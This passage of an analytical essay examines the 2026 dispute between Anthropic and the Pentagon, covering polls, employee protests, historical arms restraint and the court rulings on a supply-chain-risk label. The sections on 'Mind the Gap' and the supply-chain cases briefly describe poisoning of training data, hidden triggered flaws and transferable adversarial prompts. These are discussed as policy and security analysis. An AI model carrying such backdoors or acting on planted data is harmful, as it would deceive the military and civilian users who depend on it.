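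Another weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that guns and jet engines have settled uses, whereas the possible battlefield uses of AI keep changing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. Test pilots can establish how high a jet flies safely, and the buyer knows roughly what the jet will do for the next thirty years. Nobody has tested a general-purpose model in all the jobs that users may give it. A developer therefore has more reason than a jet manufacturer to say which uses it won't vouch for, and the Pentagon has more reason to resist a fixed list of forbidden uses. Palantir's comparison with a Marine's rifle fits even less well, because a model can be used to read private mail and a rifle can't.

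Limits can also reach the Pentagon through a contractor, which may build a military product on Claude and pass on Anthropic's terms, perhaps without the department noticing. Ball takes this worry seriously but thinks an ordinary purchasing rule could have dealt with it by barring contractors on classified AI work from imposing policy limits or accepting them from subcontractors. Anthropic would have lost its classified business under such a rule, but without being labeled a danger to national security.

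### What Americans told pollsters

Between 25 February and 12 March 2026, as the dispute came to a head, three pollsters asked Americans who should set the limits. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) sampled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. YouGov (2026) ran its poll with *The Economist*. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) sampled 1,541 registered voters.

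| Poll | Choice offered | For the company | For the military | Republicans for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | 43% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools as it wants | 44% | 25% | 24% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | The company decides, or the military may use the technology regardless (23% chose a compromise) | 42% | 17% | n/a |
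| Change Research, 8–12 March | Side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth | 47% | 31% | 14% |

The company came out ahead in each poll, but won a majority only in Morning Consult's, which gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban. Many respondents dislike those uses regardless of who forbids them. Republicans' answers varied most. In the Morning Consult poll, 65 per cent of them agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government objects. When Change Research named Anthropic and Hegseth in its question, Republicans backed Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14, which contradicts the pollster's statement that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines". The difference between the two polls is probably due in large part to wording, though Republicans had also had two more weeks to learn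 where their party's leaders stood.

Other pollsters asked what the government should do about a refusal. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted on 6–8 March, 41 per cent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, 12 per cent to require the company to allow the uses, and 16 per cent to ban the company from doing business in the United States. The poll did not offer the option of buying from another supplier, which both Amodei and Ball thought legitimate. A poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress found 53 per cent of voters against compelling companies to give unrestricted access for military operations. That 53 per cent may include people who wanted the Pentagon simply to drop Anthropic.

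The public also accepts much of what Amodei and the Pentagon agree on. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). When YouGov asked 1,120 citizens about Palantir's theses in April 2026, 52 per cent agreed with the one about Silicon Valley's moral debt and 62 per cent with the one about the Marine's rifle. The theses are long, one-sided statements, and none mentions a supplier's conditions, so people who agreed with them may still want companies to set limits.

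Many voters also share Luckey's suspicion of corporate power. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent of voters named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 per cent named big government. When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, 14 per cent the military and 14 per cent AI companies. More than half the respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

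## The case that supplying the military is a choice and can be refused

Amodei and the Pentagon disagree about the terms on which AI companies should supply the armed forces. Other critics object to supplying them at all. They include engineers who left Google over its Pentagon contract and researchers who think commercial models make military systems less secure. These critics accept that armed forces want frontier models but deny that anyone has to provide them. They also distrust the word "inevitable" because it obscures a long series of decisions.

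### The decisions behind military adoption

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reaches the military through "discretionary institutional choices", not technical necessity. These choices include a university accepting a military grant, researchers picking a licence for their work, and a department signing a partnership with a defence firm. At each point somebody could have demanded a review or refused. Where there is a credible risk of weaponisation, the paper proposes a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication.

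Its examples come mostly from universities, but Google's return to military work also took several decisions. According to The Next Web, Google removed the weapons language from its principles, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel, and then negotiated over classified work. It could have stopped after any of these. It did withdraw once, in February 2026, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had succeeded in an earlier round. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by a former research scientist there, quotes a report that Bloomberg saw records of an internal ethics review before the withdrawal.

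Suppliers also sought military buyers. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, cite a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers find targets, and Scale AI's presentation of an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. They add that AI laboratories work with militaries to train commercial models further on military data, because the models can't solve tasks too different from their original training data. This supports the critics' claim that suppliers can refuse targeting work, which requires engineers, data and a contract, but it offers little support for the same claim about paperwork, since a soldier can paste a memo into ChatGPT without anyone's help.

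In Toh and Mullins's account, the government also made choices, and the Pentagon depends on a handful of AI companies because of a policy the government could reverse. During the Second World War, US planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages for arms production. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left technology development to private companies and lost much of its own capacity to build and maintain weapons. Toh and Mullins would still have the Pentagon buy some commercial technology.

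Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that when influential people see technology as the driver of history, their belief "has real consequences", even if it is wrong. The belief is also convenient for anyone who profits from military sales, since an executive who calls a sale inevitable doesn't have to defend it. This self-interest is a good reason to examine the claim of inevitability, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

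These arguments weaken the claim that military use is inevitable more than the claim that it is predictable. Suppose a company becomes a military supplier only if five decisions all go the same way, each with a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If the decisions are independent, the chance of all five is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so an observer who thought the outcome nearly certain would be overconfident. But real decisions like these are not independent, because the same revenue and the same customer influence each of them. And if one company stops partway, another can still become a supplier. The critics have therefore shown that it is hard to predict what a particular developer will do, but not that it is hard to predict whether the military will find a supplier.

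### Personal data and new ways to attack

*Mind the Gap* is the most detailed technical argument for keeping commercial models out of military systems. It concerns intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which means finding out who and where the enemy is. In 2024, American policy on dangerous AI was mostly about whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that almost no model then reached, although a much smaller model could help to choose targets.

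Khlaaf and colleagues object first to the personal data in commercial models. Developers train these models on material from the web and from data brokers, which includes details of ordinary people's lives, so a model may connect what somebody once posted online with a military's list of targets. The paper's main precedent is Israel's use in Gaza of three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, it says, contributed to a significant civilian death toll. It acknowledges that none of the three is a general-purpose model. Their use shows what can happen when an army acts on error-prone predictions about individuals, but it isn't evidence that a language model's training data has put anyone on a target list. In a platform such as Maven, the integrator's software supplies the relevant records with each question, so the model would still receive them if developers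 removed personal data from its training material.

The other objection is that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack. An enemy can alter a model's behavior by planting material on web pages that a developer will later collect for training. It can also give the model a hidden flaw that appears only under certain conditions, or recruit one of the many workers who rate the model's answers during training. Armed forces normally guard against sabotage by documenting every component of a system and where it came from, but nobody can do that for the billions of web pages and the anonymous workforce used to train these models.

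Putting a model on a classified network blocks only some attacks. Outsiders can't query the model there, so they can't use its answers to recover its training data or build a copy. But material planted in the training data affects the model before it reaches the network. *Mind the Gap* also cites research showing that attackers can write prompts that work against many different models, so an enemy could presumably test prompts on the public version of a model it can't reach.

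The paper concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models. It concedes that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak its data, so part of the objection applies to any model used in targeting. It also quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. The Pentagon later used them in operations. The security risks are a good reason for a buyer to hold back, but the American record suggests that a determined buyer will accept them.

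### Technologies that states gave up

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collects cases in which governments or inventors delayed or abandoned a promising technology. His examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War. Many people at the time thought such technologies were bound to come. Maas has about 160 candidate cases in all, though he says many need much more analysis.

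He suspects that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget those nobody built. But a list like his can also make restraint look more common than it is. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a view of petrol engines as more masculine and to people's wish to go touring, but the weak batteries of the period explain it at least as well. The history of a technology that failed because it worked badly is weak evidence about whether states will give up one that works well.

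Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case, because states gave up something of enormous military value. By Maas's count, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. It helped that few countries could supply the materials, that bomb fuel takes large, conspicuous plants to make, and that some states could rely on an ally's weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Sahoo and colleagues compare this authority to the veto they want for AI research. The five powers that the treaty recognised as nuclear kept their weapons.

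The most advanced AI models also come from few suppliers, but they are much harder to inspect. A model runs on ordinary data-centre hardware, and the same copy can process a payroll or rank military targets, so an inspector who found it on a military server would learn very little about its use.

Biological weapons were easier to give up. They act slowly, are hard to aim, and can infect the army that releases them, so most states lost little by joining the convention that banned them in 1972. The idea of deliberate plague also horrified people. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Frontier AI, by contrast, is useful to staff officers every day and carries little stigma, since much of the public uses it at home. Some people do object strongly to particular uses, such as machines that decide whom to kill.

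Blinding lasers are closer to the dispute over AI, because governments banned one use of a technology and kept the rest. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies went on using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Governments gave up little, since their armies had barely begun to field blinding weapons and had other ways to disable an enemy. The injury also seemed especially cruel. Anthropic's two exclusions likewise rule out particular uses of a technology and allow others. A breach could be harder to detect, though, because a strike chosen by a model can look exactly like one chosen by an officer, while a banned laser would leave blinded soldiers as evidence.

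Maas doesn't claim that the history makes restraint likely for AI. States or companies held back on their own more easily when a technology would take many years, might never pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint bans possible. He was writing about whether to build advanced AI at all. Developers would give up less under a limit on military use, since they could keep selling their models to everyone else, but compliance would be harder to check. His cases therefore support a ban on specific uses more than they support the hope that armed forces will do without frontier models.

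### What company staff refused in 2026

While Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands, employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI tried to stop their own companies from accepting them. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", called on the leaders of both companies to stand together. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the signatories wanted both companies to refuse the use of their models for mass domestic surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and the total later passed 1,000.

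Employees of both companies also signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. At Google, Turner organised a petition, with about 250 signatures, asking chief scientist Jeff Dean to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. Dean signed the brief, although Google had not commented publicly.

In April, more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, went further and asked Sundar Pichai to turn down all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The organisers thought Google could not enforce this language because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They wanted no classified work "for now", which leaves room for it under some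 future system of checks.

According to Turner, news that Google had signed came out the same day. The contract says that the model "should not be used for" the two purposes without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful.

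On 5 May, staff at DeepMind in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They wanted Google to stop the US military and Israel from using its AI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory.

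Other employees resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left during the dispute in March. A Google director resigned in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner left after Google signed. Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over the company's contracts with the United States and Israel. She said she could not help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had left earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).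 Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, including its AI principles, and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

The protests had some effect on OpenAI. It had first agreed to "all lawful purposes", but after the backlash Sam Altman said he would add protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Futurism's *Open Season* recounts. Customers were leaving ChatGPT for Claude at the same time, so the change wasn't due to the employees alone. Google's staff achieved less. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on the company because they remembered 2018 and had noticed its employees' names on the court brief, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, but the hesitation lasted weeks at most.

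Turner's essay is the fullest account of an attempt to refuse from inside, though, as he admits, readers have to trust him about private conversations. He doubted that Google would mind if a hundred ordinary engineers left, so he set out to persuade the few it could hardly replace. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to profile people not already under investigation. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

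Hassabis had more reason than most to resist. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind itself signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis now says that the world has become more dangerous, that nobody can take the success of democratic values for granted, and that companies need to work with governments. Turner replies that a company can work with a government and still decline some uses. Hassabis's reasons explain why Google would supply the Pentagon, but not why it accepted terms without a binding exclusion. Dean left in August to start a company, and Turner found no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon contract.

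### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

The obvious reply to the protesters is that if one company refuses the work, a less careful one will take it. Turner largely concedes this, writing that even if Google had adopted his proposal, the Pentagon would have rejected it and xAI would have supplied its own model. Willison (2026) quotes an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders saying that the top models have "about the same performance", so a buyer who can't get one loses little by switching to another.

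*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which argues for refusal, contains a small model of the same problem. Let r be a company's restraint, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and let s be the average restraint of its rivals. The company's payoff is

β(1 − r)s + γr − κr²

The term with β is the gain from taking work that restrained rivals decline, γ is the credit for behaving ethically, and κ is the cost of restraint. The company's best level of restraint is r = (γ − βs) / 2κ, where s is its rivals' restraint. With the paper's illustrative values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), it chooses 0.25 if its rivals show no restraint and 0 if their restraint reaches 0.375. If every company reasons this way, they all settle at γ / (2κ + β), which is 0.15.

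The values are invented, but the direction of the effect matters for the open letter, whose signatories hoped that the companies would hold firm once each knew the others' positions. In the model, a company that learns that its rivals are holding back has more reason to defect. Knowing the rivals' positions helps only if something else changes the payoffs, such as a threat by irreplaceable staff to leave all the companies at once. Sahoo and colleagues solve the problem with a binding veto, but their equations assume that the veto works.

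The reply that a less careful firm would otherwise take the work justifies accepting it only if the careful firm stays careful once it has the contract. A company that promises to adjust its safeguards on request and can't see how the customer uses its model may be little more careful than the firm that would have replaced it. Given the terms of Google's contract, it is hard to say what caution the Pentagon would have lost by choosing xAI instead.

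Another reply is that military uses of a general-purpose model are harder to refuse individually than a contract for a single weapon. Google could leave the drone contest because everyone knew what the drones were for. When it licenses Gemini for all lawful purposes, its ethics reviewers don't receive a separate request for each use. To be sure of avoiding the uses they object to, the April signatories had to ask Google to give up all classified work, including translation and logistics that many of them might have accepted. A company can still refuse to supply a general-purpose model, but it has to give up more work to do so.

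Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, would leave the choice to the law rather than to companies. They expect the Pentagon to maximise its fighting power within the law and Anthropic to court its customers, and they trust neither to act in the public's interest. They write that if people find AI surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, the answer is new legal restrictions. A law would also solve the problem in the restraint model, because a company could no longer gain by taking work its rivals had refused.

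These critics can all accept the weak claim, that some military will use a released model. *Mind the Gap* grants that AI, like most technologies, has both civilian and military uses. Its warning that adversaries could use commercial models for surveillance and targeting depends on something close to the weak claim, since a hostile army needs no contract with the developer. The critics dispute the middle claim, that the developer will itself become a supplier, and the idea that it must accept whatever terms the state sets.

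## What happened when one developer refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026, after willingly supplying the military for more than a year, Anthropic refused new terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then tried to shut the company out of all defence work. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a state can compel a developer and whether a refusal changes what the military gets. Anthropic sued in two courts, so each side had a chance to contest much of the evidence.

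### From a talk about office software to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in her August 2026 judgment. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

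On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered the department to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic differed from its rivals because its model already ran on the classified networks, under terms the department had accepted.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the military. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. Lin found the private exchange respectful throughout, although both men complained about what appeared in the press.

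Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

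The law firm Venable noted the tension between these threats at the time in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). A buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the threats are not flatly contradictory. The United States, for example, launched military satellites on Russian-made rocket engines for years while it looked for a replacement. But an order under the Act would have brought the Pentagon more of the product it was about to call dangerous. Hegseth did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering, and Lin later treated the threat to use the Act as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

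Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude for its accounts, and forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells to the Pentagon, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no law authorised the ban on commercial activity.

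The department did the paperwork after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March.

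### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far its powers extend. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its main power lets the President require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before other orders. President Trump used this power in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. President Biden used another part of the Act, on gathering information from industry, to require AI companies to report on very large training runs.

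The power to give orders priority works best on a company that makes what the government needs but would rather sell it to somebody else, or later. Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon and disagreed only about the terms. The regulations that implement the Act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two exclusions were such terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten its policy for national security customers, so little about it was regularly established. The exclusions were also only contract terms, so an order to deliver the same Claude without them would not have required Anthropic to make anything new.

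An order to train a different model would have been much harder to defend. If the Pentagon had wanted a version of Claude retrained to be less reluctant, Anthropic could have answered that it did not supply one. Even if a court had backed the order, officials would have struggled to get good research from engineers who opposed the project. The government also could not have used the Act to take the model's weights, because Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

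Anthropic could neither alter nor withdraw the copy of Claude the Pentagon already had, so the Pentagon did not need the Act to keep it. The Act would have been most useful for obtaining each new model Anthropic had already trained for its other customers. That power is considerable if it holds up in court, but it is much less than control over what a developer builds.

### Two laws with nearly the same name for the danger

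Hegseth based the designation on two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under § 4713, so two courts judged nearly the same conduct, and they reached opposite results.

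| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last, general verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | Two judges to one upheld it |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could notice come afterwards? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |

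Congress wrote § 3252 after worrying in 2010 that foreign agents or criminals might slip malicious code into military systems. Its definition concerns an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. A 2012 Pentagon instruction named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Judge Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term.

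During the case, government officials backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed copy, and then argued that the company might poison the next version before delivering it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had raised a similar worry at an earlier hearing, saying that Anthropic, instead of objecting, might "manipulate the software" so that it didn't do what the department expected.

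Lin accepted that a vendor could in principle do this but found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic therefore differed from its rivals only in how far the government trusted it, and the case for distrust rested on the company's public statements and one executive's question about an operation. Lin also noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that Michael did not explain in his memorandum why those tests would miss a poisoned one. They might well miss one, since a developer can hide behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, but this is also true of tests on every other company's model.

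The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would do, but neither his finding nor his letters to Congress discussed any, including the obvious one of ending the contract. The rules also call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

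Lin's finding on free speech matters most for the question of compulsion. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have responded the same way without the speech. Lin found that the government could not prove this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and recorded no concern about its loyalty. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk "escalated" partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal.

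The judge ruled that punishing Anthropic beyond ending the purchase was unlawful. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they reasoned that Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, so in their view, training Claude to decline something the military wants manipulates the product and denies a function.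 The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had answered that it has no remote switch. The majority thought this irrelevant because the Pentagon will need newer models and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said AI would be "totally different" in three months, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This argument is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because a buyer of frontier AI depends on the supplier's future decisions as well as on the copy it has installed.

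Every frontier developer does what the majority describes. OpenAI, Google and xAI all train their models to behave in some ways and not others, and each new version could behave differently. If training counts as manipulation, all of them are potential supply chain risks, and Anthropic differs in that it refused to sign. Judge Karen Henderson made this objection in her dissent. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to choose between accepting Hegseth's terms and risking the same designation.

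Henderson interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list this way, so "knives, pistols and other articles" in a weapons law would not include umbrellas. Since the definition also lists sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, she took "manipulate" to mean acts that are deceptive and intended to subvert. It would not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Kevin Frazier supports that approach in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

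The majority has a reasonable textual answer. In 2018 Congress could have copied § 3252, but it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and legislators who change the words usually mean to change the law. But the conclusion that Congress meant to cover an open disagreement about a contract goes well beyond a wider definition, and the wording does not require it.

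The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. The two courts' findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It wrote that the department acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because Anthropic wanted more regulation of AI. Lin had found that different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiation, was decisive. The passages about the press in Michael's memorandum are direct evidence for her account, which is the more convincing one on this question.

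The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) complained that the company learned of the decision on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the penalty. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. It also thought the delay had not harmed Anthropic, because Hegseth considered the company's objections and rejected them on 3 June. On whether gentler measures would have been enough, the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

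Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups that included former judges, retired military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only brief supporting the government came from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. He argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but a poor reason to declare Anthropic a security risk, because the company would lose any veto it had once the Pentagon was no longer a customer.

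The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March. For now the § 4713 designation still applies to Anthropic, but the § 3252 designation does not.

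### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for its classified networks, and by 1 May eight companies had agreed to supply those networks. Under the earlier calculation about substitution, the Pentagon needed only one company to agree.

Moving the work took much longer. The removal order of 5 March allowed 180 days, which ended on 1 September. Michael told reporters in September that the move was about 90 per cent complete, and DefenseScoop reported in a headline that the department was poised to finish moving its classified AI work by October. On those figures, the department missed its own deadline, though perhaps by only a few weeks. It is not publicly clear whether the rest had moved by the end of October.

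The 90 per cent figure calls for some caution because Michael had good reason to report a smooth transition. It could also be a share of systems, users or work volume, which might give quite different results. If offices moved their simple tasks first, the remaining tenth may contain the work where Claude was hardest to replace. His statement that Maven had switched months earlier is more informative because Maven was the most demanding known use.

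People who had to do the work describe more trouble. The official who told DefenseScoop how much faster a personal Claude subscription was plainly did not consider the government's tools an equal substitute. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin's court that the orders had left "workflows thrown into disarray", and that firms had to re-engineer products in which they had embedded Claude. The associations were supporting Anthropic and writing in the first months, when disruption would have been worst, but their account fits how integrators use a model. A contractor can replace one model with another without rebuilding its platform, but it has to adjust prompts, repeat tests and find out where the new model fails.

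The military had a frontier model throughout this period. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and US forces reportedly used it in the Iran war after he announced the ban. The refusal therefore created months of work for the Pentagon and probably reduced quality for some users, but it is not known to have prevented any operation.

Part of that cost would have arisen anyway. The Pentagon had made awards to four developers long before the break, and would presumably have brought ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok onto the classified networks eventually. Anthropic's refusal changed how quickly that happened, and meant that Claude left when the others arrived.

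The best test of Anthropic's refusal would be whether the military now uses another company's model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, the uses that concerned Anthropic. No public evidence settles this. The Pentagon obtained wider permission from its new suppliers, though their contracts differ in what they promise. An agency can leave a permission unused for years or use it without telling anyone.

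### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the risks of dealing with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

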